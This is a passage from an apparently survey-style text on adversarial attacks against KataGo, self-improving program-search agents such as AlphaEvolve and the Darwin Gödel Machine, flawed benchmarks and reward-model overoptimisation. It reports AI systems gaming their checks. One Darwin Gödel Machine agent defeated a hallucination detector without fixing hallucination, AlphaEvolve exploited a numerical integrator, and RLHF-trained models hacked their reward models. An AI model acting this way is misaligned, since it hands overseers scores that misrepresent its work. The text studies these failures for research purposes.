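People can also learn the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose. Other players used ring attacks against several more programs.

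### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at just 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against such networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring attack.

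Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from the same run and two other defences. They trained new attackers against each defended program:

| Defence | Program attacked | Type of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
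| Training on ring and gift positions | KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | Ring, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final defender | Ring, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

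In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and KataGo loses much more. Its network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, and the gift would have been pointless even without the rule. KataGo's developer added examples of this attack and the newest ring attack to the training data in February 2024, but the May network still lost to another ring attack.

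For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training a defender against the latest attacker and training an attacker against the latest defender. In each round, the defender played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself. With enough search, the final defender nearly always beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained after it, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. Training that attacker took about a quarter as much computation as training the defender. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, took less than 5% as much. It won often at 512 visits but rarely at 4,096, so the defence made attacks trained with little computation less reliable.

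The third defence tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods and so might have trouble detecting that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They estimate that it played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of games to an adapted ring attack with twice as many visits, and it misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board.

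None of these defences made a program as reliable as a person, who can easily learn to defend against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any one fixed attack, but training against one ring did little to protect against the next. The differences between the rings hardly matter to human players.

### Why more games did not help

Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, because playing only an identical opponent may discourage exploration. For example, suppose a ring is in danger, but the network rates it as safe. One copy of the network does not attack the ring and the other does not defend it, so the ring survives and its owner wins. The network then learns from a correct result that this kind of ring is safe. Visiting a position therefore corrects an error about it only if a player makes a move that exposes the error.

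Other evidence suggests that self-play is not the only cause. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained networks for full-sized Go on a million human games instead of self-play. On 24 of the original adversary's games, a purely convolutional network had what they call an attack probability of 70.44%, compared with 23.91% for a network that alternated convolutional and transformer parts. Learning from human games therefore does not by itself prevent the weakness, presumably because those games also contain few instructive rings. The difference between the two networks suggests that the type of network matters, but Ju and colleagues used games from an old attack, whereas Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against their transformer.

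A search distribution can move along a narrow path for a long time without visiting nearby regions. By 2022, KataGo had used more than 15,000 GPU-days of computation and played far above human level, but it still could not evaluate rings of stones. A position with a ring can differ from one without a ring by a single stone. Wang and colleagues compared such a pair and found that the network's internal responses were fairly similar until a late layer, where a few components differed sharply.

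Self-play training also creates and removes weaknesses. An attack that worked on the strongest KataGo network also worked on one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an earlier one. An attack that beat the earliest of the three did not work well on the later two. Someone who tested only the earliest network would have found a real weakness but learned little about the weaknesses of the later networks.

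No program can visit every position in Go. KataGo's public run has produced about 5.4 billion rows of training data, a negligible fraction of 10¹⁷² positions. To cover the game usefully, a program has to see enough examples of each kind of position to judge others of that kind correctly. The number of kinds depends on how well the network generalizes. A person who understands one ring of stones can handle most of them, whereas the network seems to treat many variations as separate problems.

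David Wu, KataGo's developer, lists some of these variations in a discussion of *Beyond the Board: Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*. The stones inside the ring may be dead, unsettled or alive. The ring may be racing to capture another group, forming safe spaces of its own, or both. It may be solid or loosely connected, and it may contain another ring. With three more yes-or-no features on his list, these give 288 combinations, before counting how many empty points each group has next to it. He thinks too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups carries over to rings.

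When the training distribution shifts, it can also stop covering cases it once included. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page offers a network that was trained for a few extra months on 9-by-9 boards only. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks at that size, but according to the page, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other sizes.

### Training against a wider range of opponents

One response is to train against many opponents instead of the latest copy. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a method from 2017, keeps a growing set of strategies. At each step it computes the best mixture of those strategies, trains a new strategy to beat that mixture, and adds the new strategy to the set.

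In rock-paper-scissors, if the set contains only rock, the best reply is paper. Once paper is added, the best mixture is always to play paper, so the next reply is scissors. With all three in the set, the best mixture plays each a third of the time, and no reply can beat it on average. A program that learned only to beat its latest version would cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, without getting any harder to beat.

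In Go, nobody can compute the best reply, so PSRO would have to train one, as Wang and colleagues trained their adversary. PSRO's protection would then depend on how many different attacks that training finds. The nine-round defence is a reason for caution, because every attacker in it used some kind of ring, and finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, also keeps past versions as opponents. It adds agents trained to find weaknesses in the main ones, which are useful even if they would lose to most other players. Another alternative, DeepNash, directly learns an approximately unexploitable strategy. It has worked in Stratego, a board game with far more possible lines of play than Go. Both papers on KataGo propose such methods, but neither tests them against ring attacks.

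Quality-diversity search looks for many different weaknesses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a 2024 method that uses this search to find situations in which an agent plays badly. MADRID doesn't train an adversary, so it avoids the part of the attack on KataGo that took the most compute, and it works with agents of any design. An ordinary attacker isn't rewarded for finding a second weakness once it wins reliably, whereas a quality-diversity archive can store many. But the archive separates only weaknesses that its descriptor distinguishes. In Go, a descriptor that recorded the number of stones and the size of each player's territory could put a position with a dangerous ring of stones in the same cell as one with a harmless chain.

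*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also describes MAESTRO, which chooses training environments and opponents in pairs because an opponent may be hard to beat only in certain environments. Foundation-model self-play, a 2025 approach, has a language model write competing strategies as programs. A new program can use a completely different plan, whereas ordinary training adjusts the current one in small steps. But the language model's training data still influence which plans it produces, so this approach may also leave blind spots.

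### KataGo against ordinary opponents

KataGo's volunteers were still training it to fix particular blind spots in 2025. In August 2026, the project began switching its self-play to transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones, and by mid-September the highest-rated network was a transformer. Nobody appears to have published a newly trained attack on these networks. The earlier vision transformer's losses are a reason not to assume that the switch has removed the weakness, but that was a different, weaker network with much less training. The new ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from games against other KataGo networks.

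Defenders of such programs can reply that the programs remain superhuman against ordinary opponents. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. According to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, he said before the match that beating an AI in an even game was currently impossible. He won the deciding game through calm territorial play, with no reported use of a ring attack.

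The reply is correct about average strength, which may be what matters to someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games. But it assumes that opponents will keep playing normally. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to win with normal play, while a researcher who knew the ring attack could give KataGo nine and still win. Wang and colleagues note that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and that much more training against attacks might make new ones too hard to find.

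Opponents can lead a program into positions it handles badly even when they are not looking for a weakness. After the match, Shin remarked that KataGo does not take desperate risks when it is behind. His impression comes from three games, but a program that trains mostly against its equals has little chance to learn how to exploit a weaker player's mistakes. KataGo's page of extra networks has a similar warning about a small network that someone seems to have tuned to beat superhuman opponents. The network may play poor moves when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations, so the page says it might not suit people who want to review their own games.

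## Program search and self-modifying agents scored by automatic tests

In a search for better programs or mathematical objects, somebody has to write the test that scores each candidate, whereas the rules of Go determine the result of every game. Since 2025, several systems have combined such a test with an archive of past programs and a language model that proposes changes to them. The test is a verifier, so an unfamiliar candidate does not by itself make the score less accurate.

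### The AlphaEvolve loop

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that evolves computer code. The user supplies a simple starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores.

AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle. It draws a parent program from its database, along with several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model returns changes to particular passages of the parent's code. AlphaEvolve applies the changes, runs the evaluation function on the new program, and stores it with its scores. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", populations that evolve separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples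 of the measures that keep the database varied.

AlphaEvolve worked on the problem of how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the answer is six. In eleven dimensions, the best previously known arrangement had 592. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the evaluation function, which took a fixed number of directions and placed a sphere of radius 1 in each, with its centre at distance 2 from the origin. For every pair of centres at a distance d below 2, it added a penalty of 2 − d. A total of zero meant the arrangement was valid, and AlphaEvolve found a valid one with 593 spheres.

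For most such problems, the evolved program searches for an arrangement within a time limit instead of specifying one directly. It starts from the best arrangement found so far. A single call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of tested arrangements, each a chance to find a fault in the evaluation function.

Novikov and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 needed 49.

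The computation required varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues beat a published bound on one easy problem with a few dollars' worth of calls to a cheap language model, while Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing evaluating a single program. The approach no longer depends on Google's software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmark problems.

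### An agent that rewrites its own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that the user wants. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar search to the program that does the improving. It is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are infeasible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each rewrite on a coding benchmark. The benchmark score is a proxy for whether the rewrite helps, because it doesn't cover every case as a proof would.

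Each of the DGM's agents consists of a language model and a scaffold, the code around the model that contains the prompts, tools and working routine. Only the scaffold changes. In each round, the DGM picks a parent agent from its archive. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, which the parent implements in its own code. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, and if it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and enters the archive. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents attempt a further 140.

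An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = 1/(1 + exp(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the fraction of tasks it solved and n is the number of its working children. An agent that solved half its tasks and has four children has a weight of 0.10. One that solved a fifth and has no children has a weight of 0.047, so the DGM picks it about half as often. Once the stronger agent has ten children, the weaker one is slightly more likely to be picked.

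Zhang and colleagues call the second factor a novelty bonus, but it measures only how little the search has used an agent, not how much the agent differs from others. The DGM is therefore closer to optimization with an archive of earlier agents than to novelty search. The archive mattered in practice, since the best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

### Gains, comparisons and cost

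The main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems taken from real faults in open-source Python projects. An agent reads a report of the fault and changes the code, and hidden tests decide whether the change works. The other benchmark, Polyglot, has 225 smaller programming tasks in several languages. Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 rounds on each and compared it with three reduced versions:

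| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Archive, but always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Archive, but the starting agent writes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Most of the archive's benefit seems to come from being able to go back to an earlier agent after a bad change, which accounts for nearly 17 points on SWE-bench. Sometimes building on weaker agents adds about 10. Self-modification adds 11 points over a fixed agent that writes all the changes. Three runs of the full DGM on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences on Polyglot are larger than ordinary variation between runs. The SWE-bench comparison appears to rest on one run of each version, presumably because a run takes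 about two weeks and costs a lot in language model fees.

These scores are for a sample of each benchmark, and the search used the same sample to choose the best agent. On all 225 Polyglot tasks, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. If the agents solved the same sampled tasks in both evaluations, their success rate on the other 175 tasks still rose from about 14% to 29%, a smaller gain than the 24 points on the tasks that guided the search.

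Zhang and colleagues also tested the evolved scaffolds with other language models and conclude that the improvements carry over. The improvements did carry over on SWE-bench, most strikingly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. On Polyglot, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. Each gain is about three tasks out of 225, so most of the improvement on Polyglot was specific to o3-mini, the model used in the search.

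### Successors in 2026

Later systems mostly change how the search uses its archive. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent as a parent by the performance of all its descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score can be a good choice if its children do well. The survey also covers Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. In Hyperagents, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified. The DGM's agents could not change its archive or its rule for choosing parents.

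*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Earlier systems based each change to an agent on one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also compare the agent's attempts at two different tasks, or compare its attempt at one task with an attempt at the same task by an agent from another line of descent. These comparisons use records already in the archive, so they need no extra test runs.

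Liu and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that comparing failed tasks makes a successful repair more likely. Suppose a failed task depends on five parts of the scaffold, one of which is faulty. An editor who picks a part at random is right one time in five. If a second failed task depends on only two of the same parts, including the faulty one, the chance rises to one in two. The argument assumes that both failures have the same cause, and if they don't, the editor may be misled by the comparison and overlook the real fault.

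The Mendel Gödel Machine raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The scaffold evolved with that model then reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Liu and colleagues point out that 93.3% is higher than GPT-5's score, but they took that score from a public leaderboard, where GPT-5 ran without the evolved scaffold.

### When the check is wrong

An evaluation function can fail its user even though it runs every candidate. A bug may make it accept invalid candidates or reject valid ones. It may correctly check something other than what the user wanted. Or it may correctly check what the user asked for but leave out other things that matter, such as whether the result is interesting or safe.

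Georgiev and colleagues describe a clear case of a flawed evaluation function. AlphaEvolve had to find a function that maximized a certain ratio of integrals, which the evaluation function estimated numerically. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical method and got an impossibly high score.

A simpler example is a program that estimates a function's average between 0 and 1 by sampling it at 1,000 evenly spaced points. The estimate is very accurate for the smooth curves that people usually try. But if a function equals 100 within a millionth of each sampled point and 0 everywhere else, the program reports an average of 100, while the true average is about 0.2. The program had always relied on the function varying slowly between the points, but nobody had written that condition into the code because earlier candidates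 had never violated it.

Georgiev and colleagues report similar trouble when a condition such as positivity had to hold everywhere but the program tested it only at selected points. Testing such a faulty check on ordinary candidates may not reveal the fault. Confidence in a coded check therefore has to come from reasoning about the code, and past successes add little to it.

Their paper gives several examples of such reasoning. If they tried the integral problem again, they would allow only step functions with bounded values and fixed step widths, which had worked well on related problems. For the touching spheres, rounding error often kept the penalty from reaching exactly zero, so they accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰ and relied on a mathematical argument that a solution this close can be turned into an exact one. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues rounded every entry to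 an integer or half-integer so that numerical error could not make a wrong method look right.

Some claims cover more cases than a program can test. Georgiev and colleagues looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a geometry where arithmetic wraps around at a prime number p. They wanted a method of building these sets that works for infinitely many primes, but the evaluation function could test only finitely many. For one such method in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, proved a formula for the size of the sets, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean for a computer to check. The proof in four dimensions used harder mathematics that AlphaProof could not handle, so the researchers checked it by hand.

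### When the check is right but measures the wrong thing

Georgiev and colleagues also found that the search sometimes tended toward trivial solutions they wanted to avoid. Such solutions satisfy the conditions as written, so debugging the code won't help. Someone has to notice that the conditions don't express what the researchers intended.

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) accordingly leaves it to the mathematician to design scores that reflect the intended mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true if the first version of a score is quick to write and experts discover the unstated conditions only when the search violates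 them.

In a separate case study, Zhang and colleagues also used the DGM to look for ways to reduce hallucination, in which a language model makes things up. The score was based on the number of hallucinations detected, and one agent raised its score by defeating the detection method without fixing the problem.

The DGM's main experiment also depends on a proxy of this kind. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores better on coding benchmarks is also better at modifying itself, since self-modification is a coding task. The comparison with a fixed modifying agent supports this assumption, but the strength of the link probably depends on the benchmark. Most Polyglot tasks involve writing one file from scratch, whereas a scaffold has many connected files. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved only from 20.0% to 24.5% on SWE-bench, while the one evolved on SWE-bench improved from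 14.2% to 28.9% on Polyglot. The two searches used different language models, which may explain part of the gap.

### What a correct check leaves out

An automatic test can check whether an arrangement of 593 spheres is valid, but not whether the result deserves attention. A language model used for that second judgment has the weaknesses of learned judges described earlier. AlphaEvolve lets users have a language model score qualities that are hard to measure with a program, such as the simplicity of the code.

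Tests can also miss safety problems. An agent may pass every test with code that opens a security hole, since the tests check only the behaviour their writers thought of. Zhang and colleagues warn that changes made purely for a benchmark could introduce such weaknesses, and that repeated self-modification could make them worse. They ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits, kept a record of every change, and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They suggest adding safety to the score, though an agent might defeat the safety measure, as one defeated the hallucination detector. They also suggest keeping one part of the system unmodifiable so that it can evaluate and halt the rest.

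### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A benchmark can stop being a good measure even if nobody edits it. OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500. Zhang and colleagues chose it because all of its tasks were supposed to be solvable. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six engineers had examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least 59.4% of these had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

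In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests depended on details that the problem description did not require. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the description does not mention, so a correct repair that uses another function name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One description covers a single repair, but its tests come from a change to the project that made three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

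The 138 problems were chosen because a strong model had trouble with them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. As agents improved, errors in the benchmark accounted for more of its remaining difficulty. If an agent fails 250 problems, those 82 can explain at most a third of its failures. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, which leaves about 96 failures, and the 82 could explain 85% of those.

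OpenAI also found that the tested models from three companies could reproduce the original fixes or exact details of some problems, which means the models had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the problem description didn't clearly specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about that option from the project's later history. Near the top of the scale, a higher score can therefore reflect more memorization of training data.

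### Agents selected on a flawed benchmark

The audit doesn't show that the DGM's improvement was false. Tests that reject correct repairs lower an agent's score, but the starting agent and the evolved one faced the same tests with the same language model. Both could also use anything the model had memorized from its training data, though a better scaffold might have helped the evolved agent do so more often. The agent evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues consider less likely to be in the training data. This is evidence that memorization doesn't explain the whole gain.

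Faulty tests could still have misdirected the search. The model that proposed the DGM's improvements received the hidden tests for the failed task and instructions to suggest a general improvement. If the agent had failed only because it chose a different function name, there was no general weakness to find, and the round was probably wasted. The Mendel Gödel Machine may be more vulnerable. It can give extra weight to tasks that any earlier agent has failed, on the assumption that they reveal weaknesses, and a task with a broken test would qualify after the first agent tried it and failed. The proof by Liu and colleagues assumes that an agent with no relevant faults always passes.

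The danger grows as agents' scores approach the top of the benchmark. An agent scoring 50% can still gain a great deal by becoming a better programmer, but near 80%, much of the remaining gain is available only to agents that guess or remember what faulty tests require. A search that selects on the score will favour those agents. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but later audited it too and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, NeuronFeed reports.

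## Updating the evaluator as the search moves

OpenAI abandoned its coding benchmark only after agents had neared the maximum score. Designers can also update an evaluator while the search is running, either by measuring the target again on recent artifacts and correcting the proxy, or by letting the evaluators evolve alongside the artifacts.

### Surrogate-assisted illumination

MAP-Elites has to score every candidate it produces, which is impractical when a single test takes hours. An earlier project that used it to build a collection of controllers for a six-legged robot needed 20 million evaluations. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017), in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, reduced the number of slow tests by running MAP-Elites mostly on a surrogate, a fast statistical model of the test. They tried their algorithm,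 SAIL, on cross-sections of aircraft wings, aiming to reduce drag without losing lift or changing the area. Ten numbers describe each shape, and the map sorts the shapes by the height and position of their highest point into 625 cells, of which 577 are geometrically possible.

SAIL begins by running a flow simulator on 50 shapes spread evenly over the design space. It fits a Gaussian process to the results. For any new shape x, this model gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which grows with distance from the shapes already tested. MAP-Elites then fills the map using an optimistic score. Leaving out the penalties for lift and area, it is

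μ(x) + κ·σ(x)

where κ determines how much uncertainty counts. SAIL picks ten cells spread evenly across the map, runs the simulator on the shapes in them, adds the results to its data and refits the model. It repeats this until it has used 1,000 simulator runs. Finally, it fills the map once more using μ(x) alone, which gives the predicted best shape for each cell.

Suppose κ is 1 and two shapes compete for a cell. The model predicts 5 for the first, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 4.5 for the second, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding the standard deviations gives 5.2 and 5.5, so the second shape takes the cell and SAIL may test it. If it scores worse than predicted, the model lowers its prediction and becomes more certain about similar shapes, and the first shape takes the cell. Competition within cells favours designs that the model overrates, as an earlier section explained,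 so these are the designs most likely to reach the simulator, where SAIL can correct the error. SAIL has no such protection against underrating a good shape with little uncertainty, because that shape never wins a cell.

With 1,000 simulator runs, SAIL found better shapes than ordinary MAP-Elites found with 100,000. In nearly half the cells, its shape came within 5% of the best one known. Gaier and colleagues had found the best known shapes by running a separate optimizer in every cell, which took about 11.5 million simulator runs. On the final map, more than 90% of the predictions of log drag and more than 80% of the predictions of lift were within 5% of the simulator's values. The time saving was small, 12 hours against 14, because this simulator is fast and refitting the model also takes time. It would be much larger if each test took hours.

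The budget allowed fewer than two simulator runs per cell, so SAIL had never tested most of the shapes on its final map. The model could still be accurate because the ten numbers have fixed limits, and each measurement stays useful for the whole run. A search that keeps leaving its old region would keep needing new measurements. The largest drag errors clustered where the simulator often failed to produce a valid result, so extra runs there might not have helped.

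### Autofocusing and conformal prediction

Protein engineers can't always take new laboratory measurements between steps of a search, but they can still retrain their model after each step. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest a method for this called autofocusing, which refits the model to the existing measurements and gives more weight to measurements of sequences similar to those now under consideration.

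In the earlier illustration, the true value was x − 0.1x² and the proxy was a straight line. With enough data, a line refitted around the current search distribution has a mean squared error of about 0.02 wherever the search goes, whereas the original line's error kept growing. Enough old measurements still count for the refit to work well at a distance of two standard deviations, but hardly any lie nearby at five. Autofocusing therefore makes better use of the old data for a while, but it doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy or add evidence about the new region.

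Conformal prediction gives a guarantee even under feedback covariate shift, with any predictive model and a dataset of any size. To build the set of plausible values for a new protein, the method tests whether the protein, with each possible value, would look out of place among the training data after allowing for the shift, and keeps the values that pass. Because the guarantee holds only on average, Fannjiang and Listgarten consider it more useful for choosing a design algorithm or its settings than for deciding about a single protein.

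The guarantee requires knowing the ratio between the old and new distributions, and the sets can still become too wide to be useful. In a simpler version for ordinary covariate shift, each old case counts according to its importance weight. The new case also has a weight, but its error could be any size. If the new case has more than 10% of the total weight, a 90% set must include every possible value. With 10,000 old cases and a search four standard deviations away, a typical new case has a weight of about 3,000, while the old cases together have about 10,000 on average. A typical new case is therefore over the 10% limit, and the guarantee holds only because the set includes every possible value.

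### What revalidation costs

Taking new measurements is the only general way to extend either method. The number a designer needs depends on how far the search moves between checks.

Suppose she has 10,000 checks and wants them to stay worth at least 100 equally weighted ones. By the effective-sample-size formula given earlier, they will until the search has moved about 2.15 standard deviations. If the search moves 0.1 standard deviations per generation, she needs new checks after about 21 generations.

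She could also collect fewer checks at a time, but more often, because a fresh batch must contain 100·exp(s²) checks to still count as 100 after the search has moved a distance s.

| Distance between batches (standard deviations) | Checks per batch | Checks per standard deviation travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101 | 1,010 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 257 |
| 0.71 | 165 | 233 |
| 1 | 272 | 272 |
| 2.15 | 10,000 | 4,700 |

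The schedule that needs the fewest checks is about 165 every seven generations, which uses a twentieth as many per generation as 10,000 every 21. Checking every generation means running a new batch when the last one is still nearly as good.

These figures are for a search that moves in one direction, whereas a quality-diversity archive spreads in many. If one branch breeds taller robots and another breeds heavier ones, and each has moved 2.15 standard deviations, then 10,000 checks on the first branch are about as useful for evaluating the second as one check on the second itself. An archive that spreads in K unrelated directions therefore needs about K times as many checks. Over 1,000 generations, the most efficient schedule requires about 23,000 checks for one direction and more than a million for 50. The calculation assumes normal distributions of constant width and no abrupt change in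 the target between batches, so the real numbers could be very different, but the designer would still have to keep running checks for as long as the search keeps moving.

### Retraining a reward model

Developers of language models already revalidate in this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that this training causes a distribution shift. In iterated RLHF, developers therefore collect new comparisons on the latest responses and retrain the reward model before continuing. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a recent move towards updating the two models together.

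Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Instead of people, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled responses to 1,000 instructions per round. The reward models being trained had 70 million or 160 million parameters. The researchers treated the gold model's scores as the true reward, so they could measure it at any point.

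In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the trained model's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. Reweighting 1,000 old comparisons would be reliable only up to a divergence of about 7, according to the Chatterjee and Diaconis rule described earlier. So the reward model stayed useful far past the point where reweighted old data could have confirmed that it was useful. In the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained under every setting the researchers tried.

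Keeping the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the latest ones. The most reliable runs also reset the language model to its starting point each round and retrained it with the better reward model. When training instead continued from the latest version, Wolf and colleagues found that a model that had over-optimized was hard to recover. In one such setting, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This is a problem for open-ended search, which has to build on its latest artifacts and would lose these stepping stones if it restarted every round.

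Retraining can also fail to remove the vulnerability. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to reply as a clinical counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. The reward kept rising, but the score on an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to about 3.39. By the end, about 60% of replies began with "Okay". In a creative writing task, almost every story contained the word "galactic".

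The researchers collected about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies to teach the reward model which habits to penalise, added them to its original 30,000 or so, and retrained it. Its accuracy on test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained the language model against the retrained reward model, the benchmark score again rose and then fell, and most of the bad habits were new. The digit classifiers retrained on fooling images had failed in much the same way.

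Baldo and colleagues had more success with corrections during training. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent replies with their scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, which a third model applies to every reply. Penalties that no longer apply are removed. The final benchmark score was 3.80, compared with 3.37 without penalties. The method can react only to habits that have already appeared and that the second model recognizes as bad.

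Retraining can even make a reward model worse where its accuracy matters. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a feedback loop in which the language model's responses determine what the reward model learns next. If the language model exploits an error, the next round's data come mostly from the region around that error. A reward model too simple to fit the truth everywhere may then end up as a poor compromise. In the paper's small simulations, this kind of collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple, and a larger one often helped considerably.

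Gauthier and colleagues' remedy adds a correction to the reward, based on how retraining would change that reward. Suppose one response is worth 2 but scores 8, and another is worth 6 and scores 7. Ordinary training favors the first. If the correction subtracts half of each overestimate, the scores become 5 and 6.5, so training favors the second. But computing the overestimate requires the true values, so they also tried an approximation based on whether the latest retraining raised or lowered a response's score.

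They tested both versions on a small language model, with a frozen model supplying the "true" preferences and another model judging the results. Leaving out ties, the version with access to the true preferences beat ordinary iterated RLHF in 63.2% of comparisons. The approximation won 54.6% against the same baseline and clearly lost to the first version in a direct comparison.

### Evolving the scoring formula

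In all these methods, people or some substitute for them decide how the evaluator should change. Co-evolution leaves more of that to the search, by evolving the evaluators as a second population. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, tried this on two deceptive mazes. They evolved 200 robot controllers together with 200 scoring formulas. Each formula consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, a and b, and gives a robot the score

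a × 1/(distance from the goal) + b × novelty

A robot's fitness is the highest score that any formula gives it. The researchers first tried rewarding formulas whose scores tracked closeness to the goal, but this brought back the deception that the formulas were supposed to avoid. In the working version, a formula reproduces if its values of a and b differ from those of other formulas, regardless of how the robots perform.

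Each method had 500 runs per maze. A search that rewarded closeness to the goal never solved either maze. Novelty search solved the first maze 322 times and the second 10 times, and SAFE solved them 328 and 17 times. A fixed formula with a and b both set to 0.5 did about as well, with 307 and 17 successes.

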